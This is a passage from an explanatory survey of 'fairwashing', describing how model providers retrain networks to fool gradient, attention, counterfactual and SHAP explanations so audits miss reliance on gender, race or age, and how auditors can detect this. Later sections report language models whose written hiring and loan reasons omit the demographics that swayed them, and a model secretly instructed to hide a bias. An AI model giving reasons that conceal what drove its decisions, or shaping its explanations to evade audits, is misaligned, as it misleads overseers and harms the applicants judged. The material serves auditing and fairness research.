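A provider can retrain the model until it produces the attributions the provider wants. Retraining changes only the values of the model's learned parameters and leaves its structure the same, whereas scaffolding adds code that an inspector could find.

### What a gradient attribution measures

Most of this research targets explanations based on gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. If an extra £100 of income raises an applicant's score by 0.002, the gradient for income is 0.00002 per pound. The attribution of feature j is ∂f/∂xⱼ. Software can calculate gradients exactly from a neural network's parameters, and an auditor who can only query the model can estimate them by changing one feature slightly at a time.

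Several methods build on this idea. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the applicant's data. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For images, Grad-CAM combines gradients from a late layer into a coarse map of important regions.

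Gradients are poorly suited to measuring the effect of gender because they measure the effect of a slight change, and gender is coded here as either 0 or 1. Suppose a model's score depends only on gender, s, through the formula 3s² − 2s³. Women (s = 0) score 0 and men (s = 1) score 1. The gradient is 6s − 6s², which is zero at both values. Gender therefore has an attribution of zero for every applicant, even though gender alone determines the score. An auditor could detect this by switching an applicant's gender from one value to the other, as SHAP does.

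### Adding the explanation to the training objective

A neural network normally learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures its errors on labelled examples. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, start with a trained network and continue training it with an additional term:

L_C + λ · L_F

L_C is the usual loss, which keeps the network accurate. L_F measures how far the network's explanations are from those the provider wants, and λ sets the weight on L_F. In one version, the provider wants every explanation to highlight the border of the image. L_F is then the average of (hⱼ − mⱼ)² over all pixels and images, where hⱼ is a pixel's attribution and mⱼ is 1 at the border and 0 elsewhere.

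The researchers tried three such attacks on three well-known image classifiers, using LRP and Grad-CAM as the explanation methods. They counted an attack as successful on an image if the explanation moved far enough from the original or close enough to the target. On 10,000 test images, the success rate was between 52% and 99.9% for 17 of the 18 combinations of attack, classifier and explanation method, and 27% for the other. The researchers also tried a more ambitious attack, which was meant to swap the explanations for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures containing both. With LRP, it succeeded about 95% of the time on one network but never on another. Across all attacks, the networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

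Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed one network's reasoning, as a provider might claim in defence of the new explanation. They altered pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. The original explanation predicted the retrained network's behaviour about as well as it had predicted the original network's, but the new explanation did worse than a random ordering. The network was apparently still using the same parts of the image, and the new explanation was wrong.

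They also applied the attack to a network trained on the Adult Income dataset. Before the retraining, LRP gave race and sex high importance. The retraining hid both in the explanations with essentially no loss of accuracy.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate because it averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an input, so the provider has to control the model's behaviour around each input as well as at the input itself. To fool it, the researchers had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-five accuracy, which is how often the right label is among the network's top five guesses. But the noisy copies are artificial inputs, so scaffolding might still work.

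### Hiding age, gender and race in tabular data

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, used a similar method to hide sensitive attributes in four of the datasets common in fairwashing research. They retrained neural networks with up to nine hidden layers to minimise

L + (α/n) · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

Here L is the usual loss, n is the number of people, and xᵢⱼ is person i's value for the attribute that the provider wants to hide. The added term penalises the network if a slight change in that attribute would change its loss. The researchers set α to 3 and trained for 100 more rounds.

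Although the penalty covers only gradients, the attack also worked on LIME and on an approximate version of SHAP. The table shows how the average rank of gender changed on Adult Income for a network with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the most important feature to 13 for the least.

| Explanation method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 |
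| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| SHAP (approximate) | 4.5 | 12.0 |

These figures come from the training data, but the attack also worked on people who were not in that data. SHAP put gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before retraining and for almost nobody afterwards.

However, retraining changed some of the networks' decisions. The next table gives the results on test data, averaged over networks of different depths.

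| Dataset | Hidden attribute | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Age, gender or race | 2.7–3.1 | 10–11% |
| Bank Marketing | Age or marital status | 2.2–2.3 | 7–8% |
| COMPAS | Age, race or gender | 2.7–3.2 | 18–19% |
| German Credit | Age or gender | 4.2–5.8 | 16–18% |

Retraining a network to hide gender in its explanations on the Adult Income dataset changed 10.3% of its predictions and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Among 1,000 people, about 65 correct predictions therefore became wrong and 38 wrong ones became correct. The drop in accuracy is much smaller than the share of changed predictions because most of the changes cancel out. The predictions changed because the loss measures how well the network matches the true outcomes, not its earlier predictions. A regulator with a record of the old decisions could easily notice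 that about one in ten people now got a different answer.

It is also unclear how much the retrained networks still used the hidden attribute. They were more accurate than networks trained on data in which everyone had the same value for it, so Dimanov and colleagues concluded that the retrained networks were still getting information from it. This is reasonable evidence, but the SHAP result suggests otherwise. A network that had only flattened its gradients at the two values of gender, like the formula 3s² − 2s³, should still have given gender a large SHAP value. The researchers acknowledge that the retraining may have made the networks rely less on gender and more on proxies, such as the marital statuses "husband" and "wife".

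The effect on fairness was just as inconsistent. Across six measures, some networks became fairer and others less fair. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, networks with up to five hidden layers consistently became less fair, while deeper ones varied. An auditor therefore can't infer from gender's low rank that a model treats men and women similarly.

### Why decisions don't determine attributions

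In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain why a provider can change a model's gradients freely. Training determines how a model behaves on the data manifold, the thin region where real cases lie, but not elsewhere. A gradient measures how the model's output changes in every direction, including directions that lead off the manifold, and the provider can set the changes in those directions at will.

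An example with two features shows how this works. Suppose everyone in a lender's data left school at 18. Let x be the number of years since an applicant left school, and let s be the applicant's age minus 18. Age is the sensitive attribute, and s = x for every real person. The lender scores applicants with the formula

w · x + (1 − w) · s

Since s = x, the score always equals x, whatever the value of w. But the gradient is w for years since school and 1 − w for age. These are the results for a 38-year-old, with x = s = 20:

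| w | Score | Attribution to years since school | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| −9 | 20 | −9 | 10 |

All four models make the same decisions about everyone in the data. A lender can choose w = 1 to make age look irrelevant, or describe a rival's identical decisions with w = 0 to make them look ageist.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result for curved regions and smooth models. Suppose the inputs have D features but the real data vary in only d independent directions. For any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives the same outputs on all real data and has attributions close to the target. If the attributions are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared difference from the target is at most

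d / D

For images, this limit can be very small. If pictures of 1,024 pixels vary in only ten directions, it is about 0.01, and the provider can produce almost any explanation. For a lender with 14 features and data that vary in ten directions, the limit is 0.71, which barely restricts the difference. The theorem therefore gives a lender much less control over the whole explanation. But a lender may need to hide only one attribution, and one redundant feature can be enough to do that.

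### Hiding gender behind income and taxes

The researchers' credit experiment shows what a redundant feature can do. They started with a model that discriminates heavily by gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women:

score = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

A standard function then converts the score into a probability of approval. The researchers added taxes as a third feature and assumed that everyone pays 40% of their income. The quantity 0.4 · income − taxes is then zero for every real applicant, so adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes nothing:

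score = 0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · taxes

A woman with a scaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 scores −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 under the first formula and −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85 under the second. Both models give her a 30% chance of approval, compared with 72% for a man with the same income. But gender's share of the total attribution, measured by the absolute sizes of the gradients, falls from 90% in the first model to 0.06% in the second.

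The disguise leaves the weight on gender at 0.9. It works because explanations usually show attributions relative to one another. An auditor who saw the raw weights would probably be suspicious of two huge numbers that almost cancel out, and could replace taxes with 0.4 · income to recover the original formula.

The data for this experiment were synthetic. The researchers had first used two real credit datasets, but the licences didn't allow them to publish the results. The arithmetic would work for any applicants who paid a flat tax, but real taxes are not exactly proportional to income, so multiplying the difference by 1,000 would change real scores considerably. To avoid this, a lender would need a feature that was an exact function of the others, such as a debt recorded in two currencies.

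In more realistic experiments, Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers to highlight the shape of the number 42, whatever the picture showed. Unlike the earlier methods, their loss compares the new model g̃ directly with the original g:

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ · Σ ‖h(x) − t‖²

The first sum penalises any change in the outputs. The second penalises the difference between the new model's explanation, h(x), and the target, t. The resulting explanations closely resembled the target, and the networks' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. The smaller drop in accuracy suggests that matching the old outputs preserves decisions better than rewarding accuracy does, though these images were also much simpler than the ones Heo and colleagues used.

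### Projecting the explanation onto real data

Anders and colleagues propose a defence that removes the part of the gradient that the provider can set freely. The auditor keeps only the directions in which real cases vary, which together form the tangent space of the data manifold. In the example with age, real applicants lie on the line s = x, which runs in the direction (1, 1). Projecting the gradient onto that line replaces both attributions with their average:

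(w, 1 − w) → (½, ½)

The result is the same for every w, so changing w no longer helps the lender. In the credit experiment, the projection gives both the honest and the disguised formula attributions of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so gender again ranks first.

The defence works well in the credit experiment because gender is unrelated to the redundant features. In the age example, it can't show whether the lender's formula contains age, because an honest lender that scores people only by years since school would also have half the attribution assigned to age. Conditional sampling for SHAP has the same drawback.

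The split also depends on the units. If the lender recorded age in decades, s would be x/10, and the projected gradient would be about (0.99, 0.10). Multiplying by the 38-year-old's feature values gives 19.8 for years since school and 0.2 for age, so age seems to contribute only 1%. An auditor would have to put all the features on a common scale before projecting.

For real data, the auditor must also estimate which directions are possible. Anders and colleagues used two methods:

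- For simple images of digits and clothes, they found the nearest neighbours of each image and fitted a flat surface through them. They kept 30 directions, which were enough to reconstruct the images well.
- For the more varied photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset, even the nearest neighbours looked quite different from one another. The researchers instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

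The projected explanations changed much less when the provider manipulated the model, even by training it specifically to alter them. But the researchers acknowledge that estimating the tangent space is computationally demanding and difficult for larger images.

Choosing how many directions to keep is another problem, because keeping too few removes real effects and keeping too many leaves room for manipulation. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that the best generators of realistic images need almost as many directions as there are pixels. A projection onto that many directions would remove almost nothing.

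They also found that a neural network can make good predictions on new images without its gradients lining up with the data manifold. An auditor therefore can't treat a large gradient component outside the manifold as proof of tampering.

These studies estimated the manifold only for images. A lender's data contain many yes-or-no features, whose possible values are separate points rather than a smooth surface, so it isn't obvious what a tangent direction means for them. The credit experiment avoids the problem by treating gender as a continuous number.

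Baniecki and Biecek list another kind of defence: training networks so that small changes to the input or parameters cannot greatly alter their explanations. Because the provider does the training, this mainly helps providers who are already willing to cooperate.

### When does a model "use" a sensitive attribute?

In the age example, the four models in the table make identical decisions about every real applicant. It is therefore unclear in what sense only some of them use age, and using a better explainer can't resolve this.

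Judging whether a model discriminates by looking for age in its formula would make discrimination depend on notation. The model with w = 1 doesn't contain age and the one with w = 0 contains only age, but a lender could replace one formula with the other without treating any applicant differently.

Another answer is to consider someone who doesn't fit the pattern, such as a 38-year-old who left education at 22 and has x = 16 and s = 20. The model with w = 1 gives this person a score of 16, and the one with w = 0 gives a score of 20. Attributions are meant to capture this real difference in behaviour. But as long as no such person applies, the lender can choose which score the model would give them without affecting anyone.

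If such a person does apply, their score reveals how much weight the model gives to age. The score is 20 − 4w, so a score of 16 means that w is 1. One exception is enough in a model this simple, but a flexible neural network could treat that applicant as a special case, so an auditor would need many exceptions. Real people who break the usual correlations are especially useful in an audit because the provider can't change the model's answers about them without changing real decisions.

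All four models have the same parity gap between older and younger applicants, so the question matters only to an auditor who wants to know why the gap exists. If age and years since school always go together, neither the decisions nor any explanation calculated from them alone can show which of the two caused the gap. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the lender's reasons for choosing the formula.

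### Counterfactuals that depend on where the search starts

Auditors can also use counterfactuals to look for discrimination, by comparing how much refused men and refused women would have to change to be approved. If women had to raise their incomes by £15,000 on average and men by £5,000, the model would appear to treat women worse. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that pass this test but offer one group a much easier way to get approved.

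The attack exploits the way many programs search for counterfactuals. They look for an imaginary applicant z who minimises

λ · (f(z) − 1)² + d(x, z)

The first term is small if the model is likely to approve z, and the second is small if z is close to the real applicant, x. The distance d measures how much the applicant would have to change. The search starts at x and moves step by step in whichever direction improves the result, until no small step helps. It can therefore stop at a solution far from x and miss a closer one, because small steps toward the closer one would at first make the result worse.

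The provider shapes the model so that this happens to both groups. It also learns a small shift, δ, that moves the starting point for men to the other side of the ridge. In the researchers' illustration, changing a man's recorded age by half a year is enough. The training has two stages:

1. The provider looks for a small δ that would get refused men approved, while also training the model to be accurate.
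2. It keeps δ fixed and retrains the model to minimise

L + C_shifted + (C_women − C_men)²

L is the usual loss. C_women and C_men are the average costs the search finds for refused women and men, so the last term makes the two groups look equal. C_shifted is the average cost for men when the search starts from x + δ. An auditor who starts the search from the real applicants' data sees similar costs for both groups. After the audit, the lender can add δ to a man's data before running the search and offer him the lower-cost change.

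Slack and colleagues tested this with four search methods on two datasets, German Credit and Communities and Crime. In the second, they treated communities with a Black majority as the disadvantaged group and a prediction of low crime as the favourable result. The table gives the average change to the input needed to get the favourable prediction.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the shift | Reduction |
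|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter et al. | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Sparse version of Wachter et al. | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

Wachter and colleagues' method was by far the easiest to fool, perhaps because its objective is the simplest. With DiCE, the costs already differed by 7 before the shift, so a strict auditor might have been suspicious. The manipulated models were between 77.9% and 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model. The shift reduced costs less on German Credit, by roughly half. The researchers suggest this is because the search could change only seven features there, compared with 99 in Communities and Crime.

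They also tried to make the search by Wachter and colleagues more robust on Communities and Crime:

- **Changing the starting point.** Starting from a random point cut the advantage of the shift to 4.3 times, and adding random noise to the real case cut it to 1.2 times. With the noise, the manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75.3%, so cheating became more costly for the provider.
- **Using fewer features.** The manipulation became less effective as the researchers reduced the number of features in the search from 99 to 59. The model's accuracy hardly changed.
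- **Using a smaller model.** A network with a quarter of the parameters had much less room to hide cheap changes, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

Adding noise looks like the most practical of these, since the auditor can do it without the provider's cooperation. The researchers assumed that the provider knew which search method the auditor would use, which they consider realistic because regulators often publish their tests. They didn't test whether a model trained to fool one method also fools another.

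An auditor could go further by starting the search from many points and keeping the smallest change found for each person. This would help because a smaller change would alter the model's decision, but the usual search misses it. Slack and colleagues note that some counterfactual methods, such as MACE and FACE, don't rely on this step-by-step search. The attack wasn't designed for those methods, but the researchers didn't test whether they resist it.

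## Text models that hide their use of gender

A program that screens job applications may read free text instead of a table of features. Gender then appears in first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", and explanations usually highlight the words that seem to affect the decision. Many researchers took these highlights from a part of the model called attention. A provider can manipulate the highlights by adding a penalty during training, much as it can manipulate gradients. Newer language models generate written explanations, which often omit race and gender even when the provider has not tried to hide their use.

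### Why attention looked like an explanation

A neural network for text turns each word into a list of numbers, called its representation. To classify the whole text, it has to combine these representations into one summary. Attention does this with a weighted average:

summary = Σ αᵢ · hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the representation of word i and αᵢ is its attention weight. The network calculates new weights for every text. They are never negative and add up to 1, so software can easily display them as shading. If "Ms." has a weight of 0.5, a reader may naturally conclude that the word strongly influenced the decision.

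In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used attention in this way to study gender bias. They trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies, and wrote that the attention weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive" (tokens are words or parts of words). When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles, the classifier gave more attention to the word "women", which they took as a sign that it was using the word as a proxy for gender.

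### Penalising attention to gendered words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a provider could defeat such an audit. The provider lists forbidden words, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and adds this penalty to the training loss:

−λ · log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words in a text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if half the attention falls on forbidden words, and almost zero if 0.1% does. The penalty doesn't stop the network from using those words in other ways.

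The researchers tested this with models that had to tell surgeons from other physicians, using biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers strengthened the pattern by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians who weren't surgeons. The models were 96.4% accurate with the gendered words and 93.8% accurate without them, so information about gender improved their predictions.

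The table shows the results for λ = 0.1. The embedding model applies attention directly to separate words. The BiLSTM first processes the text in both directions, so each word's representation also contains information about its neighbours. BERT is a larger network with many sets of attention weights, called heads.

| Model | Accuracy before penalty | Accuracy after penalty | Attention on gendered words before | Attention on gendered words after |
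|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 4.6% |
| BiLSTM | 96.4% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 0.08% |
| BERT, average of heads | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 0.01% |
| BERT, highest head | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% | Under 0.001% |

The last row matters because a careful auditor might inspect each head separately. The provider can evade this check by penalising whichever head gives the forbidden words the most attention.

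Gendered words added only about three points of accuracy on the occupation task, so its results are only modest evidence that the retrained models still used them. A second task gives much stronger evidence. The researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female according to their pronouns and trained models to predict the label. The BiLSTM scored 100% with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. When the penalty cut its attention to the pronouns from 96.8% to less than a millionth of 1%, the model still scored 100%.

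The method failed for smaller models in one test, where models had to judge whether film reviews were positive while giving the whole review almost no attention. This is much harder than hiding the use of a few pronouns, because all the relevant text has to be hidden. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, although BERT's stayed at about 91%.

### Where the information goes

Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got around the penalty in two ways. The BiLSTM moved information about gender into the representations of neighbouring words. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the representation of "practices" can also record that the text began with "Ms.", so the network can ignore "Ms." when it calculates the average. To confirm this, the researchers set the trained model's attention on all pronouns to exactly zero, and the model still predicted gender correctly for over 99% of the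 Wikipedia biographies.

The embedding model can't do this, because it doesn't mix information between words before the attention step. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when the pronouns' attention was set to zero. Instead, it made the pronouns' representations larger. Each word contributes its attention weight times its representation, αᵢ · hᵢ, to the summary, so a weight of 0.01 on a representation of size 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on one of size 1.

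An auditor with access to the network's internals could expose the second method by displaying the size of each product instead of the weight. This wouldn't expose the first method, because the word "practices" really would contribute the information about gender.

### What readers concluded from the highlights

The researchers also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students who didn't know about the project. Each student saw 50 predictions from the original BiLSTM and 50 from the manipulated one, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the original model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The original model scored 3.00 and the manipulated model 2.67.

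Three students are too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled. The students agreed almost perfectly, probably because they all assumed that gender mattered if the model highlighted a gendered word. The study is reasonable evidence that people read highlights this way when they have no other information. Experienced auditors might have asked for another test.

### Can attention explain an honest model?

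Pruthi and colleagues joined an existing debate about whether attention explains anything even when nobody has tampered with it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: its gradient, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. Attention's rankings agreed only weakly with the others. For film reviews, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 in a BiLSTM, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and about 0.65 in a simpler model that didn't mix neighbouring words. The BiLSTM's lower correlation is consistent with its later success at hiding its use of pronouns.

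Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights in trained models and found that very different weights often gave the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. They argued that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction was therefore misleading.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the most heavily weighted part of each text from the average. On all four of their datasets, the decision stayed the same for at least 84% of the texts. This result alone doesn't show that attention misidentifies the important parts, since a review may contain several sentences that each reveal the writer's opinion. But when they removed parts in order of gradient, the decision often changed after fewer removals than when they went in order of attention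 weight. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the replacement test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. The resulting differences in attention were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's test. They then used the attention weights to guide a simple network that considered each word separately. For film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the manipulated ones, so the original weights did contain information about which words were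 useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or one that is faithful to how the model works.

An auditor looking for discrimination needs a faithful explanation. Pruthi and colleagues' result avoids the main objection to Jain and Wallace, because a single trained model produces the misleading attention weights for every text. Even if attention is informative in ordinary models, the auditor would have to know how the provider trained a particular model before relying on its attention weights.

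### Swapping the gendered words

An auditor can test the model more reliably by comparing its decisions than by reading the highlights. The auditor submits the original text and a copy in which only the gendered words are swapped, such as "Ms." for "Mr." and "she" for "he". If the decision changes, the gendered words affected it, whether the information passed through attention, neighbouring words or larger representations.

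De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their occupation classifiers on biographies after removing first names and swapping the other male and female words. The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. One classifier misclassified some female surgeons as professors or physicians but classified them correctly when their biographies used male words.

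To see how an auditor would analyse the results, suppose a company's model reads 1,000 applications in both versions. It accepts 40 people only in the female version and 10 only in the male version. The female versions have an acceptance rate 3 percentage points higher. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, gives

(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

If gender made no difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 18 is strong evidence of an effect. If the model had accepted 25 people only as women and 25 only as men, the gap would be zero, but the gendered words would still have changed 50 decisions. The auditor should therefore report both the gap and the number of changed decisions, after checking that the model gives the same answer when run twice on the same text.

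A provider could try to recognise swapped texts and treat them differently, as in scaffolding. This would be hard if the auditor changed every gendered word consistently, because the result would look like an ordinary application. A swap that left "Mr." beside "women's chess club" would be easier to recognise.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the swap test shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, not if the person were of the other gender. Men and women may describe similar careers differently. After the researchers deleted the explicit gendered words, a classifier could still guess a person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. A model could use these remaining clues and still pass the swap test.

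*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests on credit decisions that change an applicant's race but not the zip code. It instead compares each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances, so proxies such as zip codes can vary too. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't show that race itself caused a difference.

### Written reasons that leave out race and gender

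Large language models can explain a hiring decision in fluent sentences, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, which is reasoning they write before answering. Swap tests show that auditors often can't detect discrimination by reading these explanations.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave commercial and open models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, instructed them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

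The researchers searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one setting. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

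When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. College names could also suggest prestige or location, so this alone doesn't prove that race was the reason. For open models, the researchers could also edit the internal activity, which an auditor can't do through queries alone. They measured how this activity differed between Black-coded and white-coded names in a separate dataset, then moved it to the midpoint between the two. This reduced the college gap too, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

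Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. One language model suggests factors that might affect decisions and writes paired versions of each application. The researchers use McNemar's test to compare the decisions, and another model checks whether the written reasons cite the factor. They report a factor as an unmentioned bias if its effect is statistically significant and the reasons cite it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

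The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points without mentioning gender. In lending, five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was also 3.7 points higher when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

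A model that often mentions demographics may not be more honest about using them. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as citing the factor, so their method could miss a model that falsely denies using gender. An auditor should record denials separately, because a false denial is more misleading than not mentioning the factor at all.

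Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give an explanation first, and returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. If an employer's system gives answers without explanations, an auditor who asks for explanations may therefore test a less biased process than the one applicants face. More generally, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) claims in its subtitle that the effects of the test itself can rival those of demographic bias.

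Results from one model may not apply to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of racial bias reversed between models from 2023 and 2024. Telling a model to be fair may not remove its bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test even when told to ignore names and gender. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect.

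### Omission and deliberate concealment

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Walk the Talk?* that may involve both faults. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation for the first choice praised the younger candidate's problem-solving, and one for the second praised the older candidate's experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

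The swap test can't show whether anything like an intention lies behind this pattern, which resembles a person inventing excuses. A model may just be bad at describing what affects its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view, having tested whether 18 models' explanations helped other models predict their answers to similar questions. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so they contained useful information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

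If the models were mainly hiding social bias, we would expect their explanations to be misleading more often when sex or race changed between the two questions. In an income-prediction task, changing sex or race made no difference to the rate of misleading explanations, while changing education raised it by about 40%. This is evidence against systematic concealment in that task, but it is weaker evidence about hiring, where a model has probably learned that citing gender is unacceptable.

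Training can encourage unintended omissions. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to steer a language model towards responses people prefer. The reward model scores only the text, so it can penalise an answer that mentions using a stereotype but not one that uses it without saying so. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this by asking a small Llama model to fill in "his" or "her" in sentences about people in various professions without relying on stereotypes. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. The share that acknowledged using the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

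To check that the profession was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a neutral word such as "person". The difference in stereotypical answers between the two versions grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. Giving the reward model the results of this replacement reduced the misleading explanations. A developer who knew about the problem and kept using the uncorrected reward model would be harder to excuse, even if they hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

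A provider can also deliberately conceal a bias in a language model, which may take only one sentence in the model's instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues simulated this by telling a Gemma model to favour or penalise certain applicants without revealing it in its reasons. Their method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases. Such a test can establish that the reasons are misleading, but an auditor would need to see the instructions or the training records to prove that the provider intended it.

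## Choosing the data behind an explanation

A provider can mislead an auditor by choosing which people go into SHAP's background sample, without changing the model or the explanation method. Baniecki and Biecek class biased sampling as a form of data poisoning, even though every record in the sample can be real and every attribution can be correct for that sample.

### How the background sample determines an attribution

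If the model is linear and gives feature i a weight of wᵢ, comparing the applicant with one person z from the background sample gives the feature a SHAP attribution of wᵢ · (xᵢ − zᵢ). Averaging over the whole sample gives

attribution of feature i = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the sample)

If the sample's average equals the applicant's own value, the attribution is zero, however large the weight.

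Suppose a lender calculates scores as

score = 0.20 + 0.30 · s + 0.01 · income

where s is 1 for men and 0 for women, and income is in thousands of pounds. A woman who earns £30,000 scores 0.50, and a man with the same income scores 0.80. These are her attributions with four different background samples:

| People in the sample | Their average income | Their average score | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
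| Half men, half women | £35,000 | 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 10% men, 90% women | £35,000 | 0.58 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Only women | £35,000 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Only women | £50,000 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.20 |

If the sample contains only women, gender gets an attribution of zero because it can't explain why one woman scores lower than other women. The sample of high-earning women has the same average score as the balanced sample, so an auditor who checked only the scores would see nothing wrong. But any auditor who looked at the records would notice that there were no men.

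### Hiding the cause of a gap between groups

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a subtler version of this trick. Here the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone and has found a parity gap. The company says legitimate features cause the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to compare women with a background sample of men. The average attributions add up to the gap, so they seem to show how much of it comes from gender.

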